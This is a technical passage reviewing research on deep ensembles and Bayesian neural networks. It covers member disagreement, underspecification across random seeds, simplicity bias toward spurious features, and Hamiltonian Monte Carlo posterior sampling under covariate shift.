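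To judge how much the members differ, one can compare them with classifiers whose errors are independent. If two classifiers each have accuracy a on a task with C classes, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they disagree on a share of inputs equal to

2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² (C − 2)/(C − 1)

If two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes made independent errors, they would disagree on about 19% of inputs. Fort and colleagues found that independently trained networks disagree less than they would with independent errors, so different seeds tend to make the same mistakes. Even an ensemble that reached this level of disagreement would not necessarily cover the version space, because two functions that fit the training data can disagree on every new input if at least one of them is inaccurate there.

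### Members that share most of their weights

Training several full networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same variety with less. One such method, BatchEnsemble, has all members share a weight matrix W in each layer. Member i multiplies the entry in row a and column b of W by rᵢ(a) × sᵢ(b), where rᵢ and sᵢ are its own lists of numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four independent members need four million weights, whereas BatchEnsemble needs one million shared weights plus 8,000 for the members' lists.

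Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared it with a deep ensemble of four networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also tested four dropout predictions from a single network. They measured the differences between members by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. The divergence is zero if all members give the same probabilities. If half the members give one label a probability of 1 and the other half give a different label a probability of 1, the divergence is about 0.69.

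| Test images | Deep ensemble | Dropout | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy corruption | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| House numbers | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's accuracy and calibration were also close to those of a single network. In a smaller experiment on MNIST digits, its members had almost identical weights and hardly ever gave different labels, even on corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Independently trained networks differed from one another in both their weights and their labels.

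Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that the shared weights are the cause. They proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations that independent networks can. But its members could still compute very different functions. Any hidden unit can be switched off in one member by setting one of that member's factors to zero, so one member could run without the units that respond to the background and another without those that respond to the animal. Ordinary training doesn't reward such differences. Zamyatin and colleagues also note that the inventors of BatchEnsemble reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so the members may differ more at that scale.

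### Seeds that match in testing and diverge after a shift

Independently trained networks can be almost equally accurate on data like their training data and still behave very differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

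They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The early data determine this growth rate, but not β or D individually. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case, compared with about 5% in the second.

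D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent from different starting values of D, and the forecasts varied widely. The distribution of the starting values also strongly affected the distribution of the forecasts. If every run had started from nearly the same value, the forecasts would have agreed, even though the data would have been no more informative. The spread of a deep ensemble may likewise depend partly on how the designer draws the initial weights.

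D'Amour and colleagues retrained deep networks with small changes such as a new seed, checked that accuracy on familiar data stayed the same, and then tested the models on data chosen to reveal differences. Their 50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, all had an accuracy close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They found important behaviour that varied from run to run in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They describe the method as conservative, because a few retrained models do not explore the whole set of near-optimal ones.

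McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They did this 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

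On new MNLI pairs, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on HANS, a test set for detecting shallow rules, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. That rule fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On pairs in which a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from its verb, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

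These differences are large enough to help a user who compares the members' answers. The network with 0% accuracy and the one with 66% gave different answers on 66% of the swapped pairs, so an ensemble containing both would have a disagreement coverage of at least 66% on those pairs. A user who sees only the majority answer would usually see a wrong one, because most of the networks were wrong on most of the pairs.

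The loss landscape may explain this variation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 networks by the low-loss region each one lies in, and the groups were essentially the same as those formed by separating networks that used grammar from networks that relied on shared words. The networks ended up in different regions even though every run began from the same pretrained BERT.

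### Errors that every seed shares

The same 100 networks mostly agreed on the new MNLI pairs, with any two giving different labels to only 6.9% of them on average. With three classes and an accuracy of about 84%, two networks would disagree on about 28% if their errors were independent. All 100 networks were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 pairs, although McCoy and colleagues think some of those pairs have incorrect labels.

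On HANS, nearly all the networks misread passive sentences, accepting that "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". The best network was right on only 4% of such pairs, and the mean was about 1%. Five randomly chosen networks would therefore all give the same wrong answer on at least about 95% of the pairs. If BERT can also learn to handle passives while fitting MNLI equally well, that agreement is misleading, because other functions that fit the training data would disagree. McCoy and colleagues suggest that repeating BERT's pretraining with new seeds might produce more variety, but new seeds don't help when training favours the same spurious feature every time.

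A shared error can also make numerical predictions look too certain. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, found a case where deep ensembles estimated uncertainty badly, although Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate them as the gold standard for this. Chavare trained ten networks with different seeds on 85 detailed physical simulations of a car crash and tested them on five others. The networks predicted how far a point on the car's bumper beam moves, given the thickness of two steel parts.

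The ensemble's uncertainty band extended two standard deviations above and below the members' mean. If the errors had followed a bell curve with that spread, the band would have contained the simulated position at about 95% of the time steps, but it did so at only 42%. In two of the five test simulations, the band contained the position at only 5% and 6% of the time steps. The members' predictions in those two were so similar that the bands were only 2 to 4 millimetres wide, compared with a total movement of about 180 millimetres, but nearly all the members were wrong in the same direction.

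In the other three simulations, the bands were 10 to 11 millimetres wide and contained the simulated position 65% to 67% of the time. Most of the extra width came from one network that had trained badly. Its training loss was nearly twice that of the other nine, so under a strict tolerance it would not count as fitting the data. Without it, the bands would have been narrower and would probably have missed the simulated position more often.

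The experiment was small, with five test simulations and one point on the beam. It also doesn't show whether the agreement was false in the sense used here, because the spread between members would look the same under two explanations. The architecture may have been able to represent a function that fits the 85 simulations and predicts the other five correctly, but that the ensemble missed. Or the architecture may have been unsuited to the task, in which case no number of seeds would have helped.

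Chavare's single network with dropout gave bands about 14 millimetres wide that contained the simulated position at every time step, but its average error was 4.5%, compared with 2.9% for the ensemble. The bands' coverage is compatible with the finding of Fort and colleagues that dropout explores only the surroundings of one trained network, because a band can be wide enough to contain the simulated position without containing any better function.

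### How quickly more members stop helping

Most of the benefit of an ensemble comes from its first few members. Zamyatin and colleagues chose four members for their experiments partly because Ovadia and colleagues had found diminishing returns beyond five. That finding is about the quality of the averaged prediction, such as its accuracy and calibration, and doesn't show how many different functions the members represent.

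The average improves quickly and then levels off because, if M members vary independently around some mean prediction, the variance of their average is 1/M of a single member's variance. Averaging five members removes 80% of the variance, and averaging a hundred removes 99%. But the chance of including a function that only 1% of seeds find keeps rising, from about 5% with five members to 63% with a hundred. An experimenter who stops at five members because the accuracy has levelled off may therefore miss most of the coverage that further seeds would add.

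Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between members. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, use an exact formula for this:

average error of the members = error of the averaged prediction + gain from averaging

Error here means the logarithmic loss, or the corresponding distance from the ideal prediction. Suppose a photograph shows a cow and two members give "cow" probabilities of 20% and 40%. Their losses, −ln 0.2 and −ln 0.4, average about 1.26. The averaged prediction gives "cow" 30%, for a loss of about 1.20. Averaging has removed 0.06, and the remaining 1.20 is error that both members share. The gain is zero only if the members agree, so disagreement indicates the removable part of the error but gives no information about the shared part.

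Hülskamp and colleagues applied this to networks that learn from many artificial datasets how to make predictions on new tables of data. Averaging eight networks, or four of the largest kind, improved the logarithmic score by 1.7% to 3.1%. As they increased the number of artificial datasets used for training, the part of the error caused by having too few datasets fell by a factor of 30 to 50, but disagreement between networks soon levelled off. Over the later part of this increase, the share of inputs on which two networks gave different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%.

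Disagreement also fell, from 7.5% to 5.9%, when the networks grew from 1.5 million to 9 million weights. Each network in these experiments had its own training data as well as its own seed. Members of a deep ensemble share their training data, so they might disagree even less.

### An infinite ensemble and one infinitely wide network

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved that, for a simplified kind of network, averaging infinitely many members gives exactly the same predictions as training one infinitely wide member. Their models are random-feature regressors, which, as in the method of Livni and colleagues, have one hidden layer with random, fixed weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights θ. With D hidden units, each of which computes a feature φ of the input x from its own random weights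 ω, the prediction is

h(x) = (1/√D) × [θ₁ φ(ω₁, x) + … + θ_D φ(ω_D, x)]

The theorem applies when each member has more features than there are training examples. Infinitely many choices of output weights then fit the data exactly. Each member uses the choice with the smallest norm, which gradient descent also finds if the output weights start at zero. All members have the same training data, but each has its own random features.

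To see why the theorem holds, we can split each feature's value on a new input into a fixed weighted sum of its values on the training inputs, plus a remainder. Without the remainders, every member would predict the same weighted sum of the training labels, because every member fits those labels exactly. This sum is the infinitely wide model's prediction. The remainders add an error to each member's prediction, and Dern and colleagues proved that these errors average to zero.

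The proof mainly assumes that extreme feature values are rare enough and that the features are varied enough for a member to fit any labels. The second assumption fails for exact ReLU units but holds for arbitrarily close smooth approximations of them. Unlike earlier proofs, this one does not require the features to follow a Gaussian distribution. With a small penalty on the output weights, the two predictions are no longer identical, but their difference is at most proportional to the penalty.

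The result also holds approximately for finite models. Dern and colleagues showed that when D is large, an ensemble of M members with D features each gives predictions close to those of one model with M × D features. They found a similar but less exact match for ordinary neural networks trained to predict house prices. Hülskamp and colleagues report that, on tables of 1,000 rows, an ensemble of networks of one size performed about as well as a single network of the next size up.

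If the same holds for a deep ensemble, averaging its members does not protect against errors that one very large network would make, such as classifying by background. But the theorem fixes only the average, and many different ensembles have the same average. If the infinitely wide model predicts 0 on some input, half of the ensemble's members could predict 1 and half −1, or every member could predict 0. Only in the first case could a user tell from the members' disagreement that the data leave the answer open.

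Which of these is closer to the truth depends on the width. Since the average equals the infinitely wide model, the variance between members is the expected squared difference between a single member and that model. It therefore measures how much a prediction would change if the network became much wider. For Gaussian features and N training examples, the variance at x is

r²(x) × ‖h∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

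where ‖h∞‖ is the norm of the infinitely wide model and r²(x) measures how poorly the training inputs determine the value at x. In this special case, the members do differ most where the data are least informative. With 1,000 examples, increasing the number of features from 2,000 to 10,000 divides the variance by nine. For other features, the variance need not be proportional to r²(x), and in experiments with ReLU features Dern and colleagues found that the two could be very different. A small spread is then no guarantee that the training inputs determine the answer.

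D'Amour and colleagues also analysed random-feature models and found large differences between the members. The differences remain because they let the number of features grow in proportion to the number of examples, and the spread vanishes only when the features far outnumber the examples. Two models with different random features had the same error on familiar data, but their predictions differed nearly as much as that error allowed. A small change to the inputs, designed to raise one model's error, could triple it and leave the other's almost unchanged.

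### Disagreement between wider networks

The spread between members may shrink with width in real networks too. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts from a case where the reason is clear, in which each member is itself a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same mean prediction, so the disagreement between groups approaches zero, even though the networks inside each group differ as much as before. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on images of house numbers, and their disagreement became slightly less useful for detecting that the images were unfamiliar.

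Kirsch's implicit ensembling hypothesis is that a wide network acts like one of these groups. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, which may average out differences within the network before they reach the final output. In theory, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function under suitable conditions on the initial weights and the learning rate, which fits this hypothesis.

Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST digits, varying the width of the networks from one ensemble to the next. Members of the wider ensembles disagreed less on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, although accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement still became slightly better at separating clothing from digits, because this depends on whether clothing produces more disagreement than digits do, not on how much disagreement there is overall.

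Coverage depends on the absolute amount of disagreement. A wider network can compute any function that a narrower one can by ignoring its extra units, so the disagreement region stays the same or grows. If the ensemble members also disagree on fewer inputs, disagreement coverage must fall. Wider networks may predict better, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the training data determine the answer.

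To test whether the variety is hidden inside a wide network, Kirsch searched a single wide network trained on MNIST for ten smaller networks, by learning which rows and columns of each weight matrix to keep. The search favoured selections that fitted the training data and differed from one another. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. One network can therefore contain several sub-networks with different outputs, but the search rewarded different selections, so it may have created some of the variety it found. Kirsch accepts that the result does not prove that implicit ensembling causes the loss of disagreement.

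A second experiment used pretrained image networks. These networks compute features for each part of an image and average them before choosing a label. Kirsch removed the averaging, so that each part gave its own prediction, and treated those predictions as an ensemble. Disagreement between the parts was a useful sign of likely errors in only some networks, and the calibration was often worse than the original network's. The parts also contain different pieces of the image, so a network that had learned only one rule could still give different labels to a part that shows only sand and a part that shows only a cow.

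## Why do ensemble members often rely on the same spurious feature?

Gradient training tends to use the simplest cue that predicts the labels and ignore more complex ones. This tendency is called simplicity bias. If one cue is clearly the simplest, every member of a deep ensemble tends to use it, even when it is a spurious feature such as an image's background. Whether a new seed changes a network's behaviour seems to depend on how strongly training favours one cue over the others. In an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, 100 BERT networks differed widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped, but nearly all misread passive sentences.

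### Simple and complex cues

Shah and colleagues measure a cue's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. In their artificial data, a linear cue needs one piece. A slab cue, in which the classes alternate in bands, needs four pieces if there are five bands and six if there are seven.

One dataset had a single linear cue and 49 five-band cues, and each cue predicted every label. All the networks trained on it, including convolutional and recurrent ones, used only the linear cue. Randomising that cue reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 five-band cues at once had no effect. The result was the same with 249 five-band cues. Given one five-band cue and many seven-band cues, the networks used only the five-band cue.

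The networks could learn the complex cues. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear cue, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slab cues. Changing the optimiser, the dropout rate or the scale of the initial weights did not alter the networks' reliance on the linear cue.

Very different starting weights did weaken the preference for simple cues. Shah and colleagues took a network that already used more complex, seven-band cues, mixed its weights with random ones, and trained the result on data that also contained a linear cue. If at least half of the mixture was random, the trained network used only the linear cue. Even with no random weights mixed in, training added some reliance on the linear cue. An ordinary random seed does not produce starting weights that already use a complex cue.

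Networks can rely on the simple cue even when it is less accurate than more complex ones. In another dataset, the linear cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of 49 seven-band cues could give 100%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks and kept the best. These networks still relied on the linear cue alone and scored about 95% on new data.

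### Why training favours the simple cue

Shah and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified case with d inputs. The linear cue x1 equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The slab cue x2 is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. The other d − 2 inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLUs, and training changes only the weights into that layer, which start small.

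For a given hidden unit, the training examples that affect the linear cue's weight all push it in the same direction, because x1 always has the same sign as the label. Positive examples with x2 = +1 and x2 = −1 push the slab cue's weight in opposite directions, so their effects nearly cancel. Negative examples don't affect this weight because their x2 is zero. A small imbalance remains if the unit responds to one value of x2 more often than to the other, but it is proportional to the slab weight, which is tiny.

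With a learning rate of η, the linear weight therefore reaches a size of about 2/√k after roughly 4/η steps. The network's output is then close to the correct label, +1 or −1, where the loss in this proof falls to zero and learning stops. The slab weight is still about as small as at the start. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the linear weight is larger by a factor on the order of √d, which is 100 for 10,000 inputs. If d is large, this holds for almost every draw of the initial weights, so all members of a small ensemble would almost certainly use the linear cue.

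Longer training need not change this. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) analysed infinitely wide networks and a loss that never quite reaches zero. Their theorem covers many kinds of complex cue, provided that the cues are independent within each class and only one is linear. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, it ends at a single function that depends only on the linear cue. Different seeds would then all lead to the same function.

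In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a related result for a complex cue that combines two inputs. Every input is +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two inputs, so it is positive if they differ and negative if they match. Neither of these inputs predicts the label on its own. A third input is a spurious feature that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

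Early in training, the weights for both cues grow exponentially, but the spurious feature starts ahead by a factor of about √d. The network soon uses it to classify most examples correctly with high confidence. These examples then have little effect on further training, so the XOR weights almost stop growing. In the proof by Shah and colleagues, the slab weight fails to grow before learning ends, whereas here the growth of the spurious feature also suppresses the XOR cue. Once the network has seen as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without a spurious feature present, its accuracy is close to 100% where the spurious feature matches the label and close to zero where it does not.

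The proof requires λ to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. If exceptions are more common, the network keeps getting them wrong, and these errors push it toward XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long this takes in an idealised model of a single hidden unit. If the XOR weight starts at w₀, it overtakes the spurious one after a time of about

ln(√g / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), where g = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

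and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01, this is about 13 if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 59 if 1% are, and 404 if 0.1% are. As λ approaches zero, which is complete correlation, the time grows without limit. In simulations of full networks with enough exceptions, some hidden units learned XOR while others kept the spurious feature.

### What changing the seed can do

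In one test of whether ensembles reduce simplicity bias, Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on data in which each cue had five bands and predicted every label, so none was simpler than another. They kept the training set small enough for the networks to overfit, and each network scored about 75% on new data. Networks trained from different seeds relied on different cues. Averaging five networks raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and averaging ten by about 20.

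We would expect these gains if the members made independent errors. A majority vote of five classifiers with independent errors and 75% accuracy each would be right about 90% of the time. A vote of ten would be right about 95% of the time if ties were broken at random.

The second kind of data had one noisy linear cue and many seven-band cues that predicted every label. The linear cue was uninformative in half of the examples, so a network that relied on it could classify only 75% of new inputs correctly, getting all of the informative half right and guessing correctly on half of the rest. Every network still relied on the linear cue, and they all made mistakes on the same inputs. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks also reached only 75% accuracy.

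| Cues in the data | Cues the members used | One network | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally simple, all clean | Different ones | About 75% | About 90% | About 95% |
| One simple and noisy, the rest complex and clean | All the noisy one | About 75% | 75% | 75% |

Different random seeds can lead ensemble members to use different cues when the network has no strong preference among them, but seeds do not change a strong preference. When there is no preference, even a small ensemble can have good disagreement coverage. Suppose there are 50 equally simple cues with two values each, and ten members each use a different one. The ensemble includes only 20% of the single-cue rules, but its members disagree on about 99.8% of the unseen patterns of cue values. If all ten use the same cue, they agree on every unseen pattern, even though other cues would give different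 predictions.

The same preference appears in images. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on handwritten digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks. All four relied on the digit, and randomising the photograph made no difference. Zeros were paired with cars in training, so the members of an ensemble of such networks would all classify a zero joined to a truck as a car.

The preference also depends on the network's design. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the activation function, which sets how each unit responds to its input, can make a network rely more on the photograph in such pairs. That network is still less accurate on the photographs than one trained on data where only the photograph predicts the label. Shah and colleagues saw no such effect with four common activation functions on slab data. The members of a deep ensemble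 all share one architecture, so an ensemble with several activation functions might cover cues that different seeds miss.

### Disagreement when the shared cue is missing

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, report a result that seems to contradict this account. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes, 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, coloured the images red, green or blue according to class, and trained ensembles of three networks on them. When tested on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from training, the members of an ensemble often chose three different classes, each with almost complete confidence, even though colour is a very simple cue that one might expect them all to use in the same way. Ensembles trained on uncoloured digits rarely disagreed so completely.

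As in the earlier example of grey digits, members that all rely on colour can still disagree when colour is missing, because the training data do not determine their answers for such inputs. The ensemble's accuracy supports this explanation. On uncoloured digits from 1 to 9, it was right only 41% of the time, compared with 97% for an ensemble trained without colour and 33% for guessing.

Wimmer and colleagues say the conflict affects most of the test images, but their plots show only the 20% of predictions with the most uncertainty. If three confident members each chose among three classes at random, all three would differ on 2/9 of the images, or 22%, which is enough to fill such a plot. The members therefore need not have learned different rules to produce these results.

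Members sometimes agree even when the cue is missing. In another version of the experiment, only a single pixel in the corner of each image was coloured. When every training image had this coloured pixel, the members disagreed on the zeros at first but began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that members may not disagree at all if they all learn the same shortcut.

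### Cues that a network encodes but does not use

A network that bases its answers on the background may still have internal features that contain enough information to identify the animal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that ordinary training often produces features of both the background and the object. Their method trains a new last layer on a small, balanced dataset and leaves the other layers unchanged. In the cow and camel example, this dataset would show each animal equally often on grass and on sand. The new layer can then give more weight to the features that represent the animal.

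The simulations of LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest why retraining the last layer works. If some hidden units represent XOR and others represent the spurious feature, a new last layer can give more weight to the XOR units. But the XOR units developed only when the spurious feature mispredicted the label often enough. When the spurious feature almost always matches the label, the XOR weights stay small, so a new last layer can recover little.

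Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, tested the method on photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs joined to handwritten digits. In training, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. A network could therefore label every image correctly by reading the digit and telling vehicles from animals, without learning how cats differ from dogs. When Du paired the digits and photographs freely, the network labelled 99% of the dogs joined to the "cat" digit as cats.

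The original network's overall accuracy on these new pairs was 49%. Retraining the last layer on data like the test set raised this to 68%, while a network trained on the photographs alone reached 88%. The features therefore contained some information that the network had failed to use, but retraining closed only about half of the gap. The original network correctly distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time, so it had learned what it needed from the photographs.

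Some information about the intended feature may disappear before the last layer. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, trained a network on digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks, then tried to identify the photograph from each layer's activity with a simple linear classifier. The classifier partly worked on the earlier layers, but later layers suppressed the information. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shallow layers contribute to reliance on the spurious feature mostly by encoding it, and deep layers mostly by losing information about the intended feature.

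### Ensembles that share a pretrained network

To save computation, a designer can build all the members on one pretrained network, called a backbone, and give each member its own final layers, called a head. If the backbone has lost the information that distinguishes the animals, no head can use it, however many seeds the designer tries. A backbone pretrained on a broad range of images is more likely to encode both the animal and the background, because they vary separately in such data. Some heads that fit the cow and camel photographs would then use the animal, and others the background.

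Heads trained from different seeds may still all rely on the same features, even when other useful ones are available. Morwani and colleagues trained small networks as heads on a frozen backbone that computes 2,048 features for each image. On Waterbirds, a head's answers depended almost entirely on three directions in the space of these features. Replacing the components outside those directions with values from another image reduced the head's accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%. A new head trained without the three directions was still accurate, so the backbone's features contained useful information that the first head had ignored.

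Morwani and colleagues trained two heads independently on all the features for Waterbirds, and the less accurate head made about 97% of the other's mistakes. When they instead trained the second head without the first head's main directions, the overlap fell to about 85%. Shared mistakes are only indirect evidence of shared cues, because some images may be hard to classify by any cue.

Retraining the last layer could give the ensemble a head that uses the animal, but this requires a balanced dataset, which includes labelled cows on sand. If those examples were in the training set, the background classifier would no longer fit it. A designer without such labels needs another way to make the heads differ, such as training them to disagree on unlabelled images.

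## Does sampling the Bayesian posterior cover more than an ensemble?

Gradient training produces one network per run, and all the runs may end up using the same cue. Bayesian inference instead assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. Before training, the designer chooses a prior over the weights, commonly a bell curve centred on zero for each one. Conditioning the prior on the training data D gives the posterior:

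p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w)

Here p(w) is the prior probability of the weights w, and p(D | w), the likelihood, is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the training labels. A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging the outputs of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. This is called Bayesian model averaging. No formula gives this average for a neural network, so researchers sample settings from the posterior and average their outputs. The sampled networks form an ensemble.

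The posterior is a natural candidate for covering the version space because it gives some probability to every function that fits the data, unless the prior gave that function none. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 9% to the background classifier and 1% to the animal classifier, and no other function fits the cow and camel photographs. If the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit and 0 for the rest, the posterior probabilities are 90% and 10%. Then 29 independent samples have a 95% chance of including the animal classifier, even if gradient training would produce the background classifier every time. Samples still miss functions with a very small posterior probability, just as a deep ensemble misses functions that training produces from only a few seeds.

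### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a hilly surface. The surface's height is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so more probable weights lie lower. Each round, HMC gives the particle a random momentum and simulates its path in many small steps. Each step uses the slope to update the momentum by half a step, moves the weights, and then updates the momentum by another half step. The momentum can carry the particle uphill, whereas gradient training mostly moves downhill.

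A perfect simulation would keep the particle's total energy (its height plus its energy of motion) constant. At the end of the path, the program accepts the new weights if the total has not risen. If it has risen by E, the program accepts them with probability e^(−E), which is 37% for a rise of 1. If the program rejects them, it counts the old weights as a sample again. Accepting or rejecting weights this way corrects for the simulation's errors, so over enough rounds the samples follow the posterior.

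Each small step of full-batch HMC uses the slope computed from the entire training set. Using a small batch of examples would be much faster but would bias the samples. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used full-batch HMC despite the computation required, so that they would have a reference for judging faster methods. They sampled the weights of a 20-layer image network using 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images.

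Each round took 70,248 steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Larger steps would have saved time but made the simulation less accurate. In a test with steps 50 times as large, the average probability of acceptance fell from 72% to 12.5%. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains (separate runs from different initial weights), discarded the first 50 rounds of each, and kept the next 240, for a total of 720 samples. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training set, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

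### More accurate on familiar images, less accurate on corrupted ones

The averaged HMC samples classified new CIFAR-10 images more accurately than the deep ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues then tested both on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. The table also includes SGLD, a sampler that uses less compute than HMC by working with small batches and skipping the acceptance step.

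| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

HMC, the most faithful sampler, was the best of the four on familiar images but slightly worse than a single network on corrupted ones. It also beat the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 and on a set of film reviews.

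The HMC average and the ensemble average gave different labels to 8.5% of the familiar images and 20.7% of the corrupted ones. One HMC chain differed from the average of the other two less often, on 6% of the familiar images and 14% of the corrupted ones. HMC and the deep ensemble therefore seem to represent different mixtures of functions, but comparing their averages does not show which functions each mixture contains.

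Izmailov and colleagues also checked whether the predictions from one chain vary as much as those from several. They used R-hat, a statistic that compares the spread of a prediction across all the chains with its spread within each chain. A value near 1 means pooling the chains adds little variety. On the CIFAR-10 test images, R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities. R-hat was much larger for some individual weights, so the chains were in different parts of weight space but produced a similar range of predictions.

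This suggests that a single chain can move between networks that compute quite different functions, through connected regions like the curved low-loss paths that connect ensemble members. But the check used familiar images, and R-hat would also be near 1 if all three chains had missed the same functions. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out large undiscovered regions of the posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that later researchers have questioned whether these chains explored the full posterior.

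### Weights that the training data do not determine

A second paper explains the poor results on corrupted images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, start from the black borders of MNIST digits. If a pixel is zero in every training image, its weights are always multiplied by zero and cannot affect the fit. Let u be one of these weights and v all the others, and suppose that the prior treats u and v as independent. The likelihood then depends only on v, so

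p(u, v | D) ∝ p(D | v) p(v) × p(u)

Conditioning on the data changes the distribution of v, but u keeps its prior distribution. Every posterior sample therefore has a random weight on that pixel, which affects the output only when a new image has a nonzero value there.

For example, suppose 50 border pixels are 0 in every training image and 1 in a new image. In their MNIST experiments, Izmailov and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight. The 50 pixels then add the sum of 50 independent random weights to the input of each first-layer unit. This sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71.

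These random contributions do not cancel in the average, because the network is nonlinear. If a ReLU's input would otherwise be zero, the noise makes it positive in half the samples and negative in the rest. Only the positive values pass through, so the average output rises from zero to about 0.28. In a Bayesian model that is linear in its weights, with a prior centred on zero, the average prediction would stay the same and only the spread would grow.

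Training a network with weight decay corresponds to finding the most probable setting of the weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. For a weight that doesn't affect the fit, the most probable value is the peak of the prior, which is zero. The unseen pixels therefore have no effect on the output of a MAP network, or of any member of a deep ensemble trained this way. Without weight decay, these weights stay at their initial random values. Those values are usually small, which is probably why ordinary networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust.

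For a fully connected network on MNIST, Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of the HMC average from 98.2% to 43.2% and that of the MAP network from 98.5% to 70.6%. The two were about equally accurate on images with added stripes.

Always-black pixels are a special case of a linear dependence in the data. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. More generally, if some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image, so a black corner causes no problem by itself, but the same argument applies to linear dependencies within the small patches it processes.

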